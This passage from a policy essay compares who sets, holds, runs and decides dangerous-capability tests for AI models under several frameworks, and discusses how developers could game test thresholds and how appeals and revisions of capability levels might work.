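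| Arrangement | Sets the scale | Keeps the tests | Runs the tests | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | Developer | Mostly the developer | Developer and invited testers | Developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies, including the NSA | The same agencies | Not public | NSA director |
| AISI | Developer | AISI | AISI | Developer |
| CAISSI agreements | Developer | CAISSI and its partners | CAISSI | Developer |
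| EU AI Act | Developer, within EU rules | Mostly the developer | Developer; the Commission can run its own | Developer; the Commission can intervene |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer; the state can check its claims |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Law sets the harm limits | Mostly the developer | Developer and independent evaluators | Government can block a release |

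### How developers could game a threshold

Someone other than the developer should keep the tests, so that the developer can't train its model to fail them. CAISSI has started to build private tests with the data company Scale AI. Their first benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. A Scale executive quoted in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* says the data is held out so that models can't have seen it before. The best models answer about 67% of the questions correctly, so the test can still distinguish them from more capable models.

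A developer could also choose a lenient tester. Even if every tester is honest, the developer could hire several and report only the lowest score, which may fall below the threshold by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30%, the threshold is 25%, and each tester makes 60 attempts. One tester has about a 16% chance of measuring a rate below the threshold. With three testers, the chance that at least one does so is 41%, and with five it is 58%.

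Having a regulator assign the tester, as in Liu's proposal, would prevent this. So would requiring developers to register every test before it starts and report all the results. If a regulator pooled the 180 attempts from the three laboratories, the chance of a score below the threshold would fall to about 6%.

Evaluators who work inside a company see more than an outside laboratory does and could notice tests the company did not report. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has agreed to allow at least some form of this. But a company can presumably end the arrangement, which may discourage the evaluators from reporting something embarrassing.

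Finally, a developer could stop training just below a threshold, or release the weaker of two versions. This isn't always bad, since a threshold is meant to discourage the release of dangerous models. It becomes a problem if the measurement is imprecise, or if users can easily raise the model's capability above the threshold with better tools. A safety margin deals with both problems, and in a graded battery the model would still get the safeguards for the level below.

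A secret threshold is harder to aim for. This is a better argument for secrecy than the one about attack knowledge, since nobody can learn how to attack anything from a pass mark alone. But the order lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, and lets agencies share their assessments. If a model that scores 40 isn't covered and one that scores 60 is, the threshold is between them, and each further model can narrow the gap. The agencies could limit the number of requests or withhold exact scores. A secret threshold would also prevent honest developers from preparing safeguards in advance.

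None of these rules covers models that exceed a threshold only in combination. De Mooy warns that important abilities increasingly come from systems of interacting models, so the tester would have to run the battery on the combination that people will use.

### Appealing or revising a level

De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation of any decision, with only narrow omissions for national security, and to be able to appeal to another government authority. The review would have to end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

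A developer can't easily challenge a test that it isn't allowed to see. A second team with security clearance could instead check the disputed questions and repeat the test. If the first team saw 2 successes in 5 attempts, for example, the second might make 60 attempts under the same conditions. One of the research centres in Liu's proposal could do this work, as long as it hadn't carried out the original assessment.

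Letting a developer release its model if the agency misses its deadline protects the developer from politically motivated government delays. But it would be a bad rule if the model were dangerous and the agency missed the deadline because it was understaffed. One compromise would be to allow release after the deadline but require the safeguards for the higher level until the agency decides.

An appeal system also tends to push levels down, because developers have reason to appeal only against levels that are too high. Someone else therefore needs the right to ask for a higher level. The independent assessor is the obvious choice, and another agency or a foreign institute that had tested the same model could also have that right.

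The scale will need revision as tests become too easy and threats change. The EU already allows developers to request a reassessment six months after the Commission designates their model as posing systemic risk, but they must give new reasons. For a graded battery, the body that sets the scale could publish each proposed change with its reasons, then grade a few older models under both versions. If a new threshold moved several of them to a lower level, everyone could see that the scale had become more lenient.
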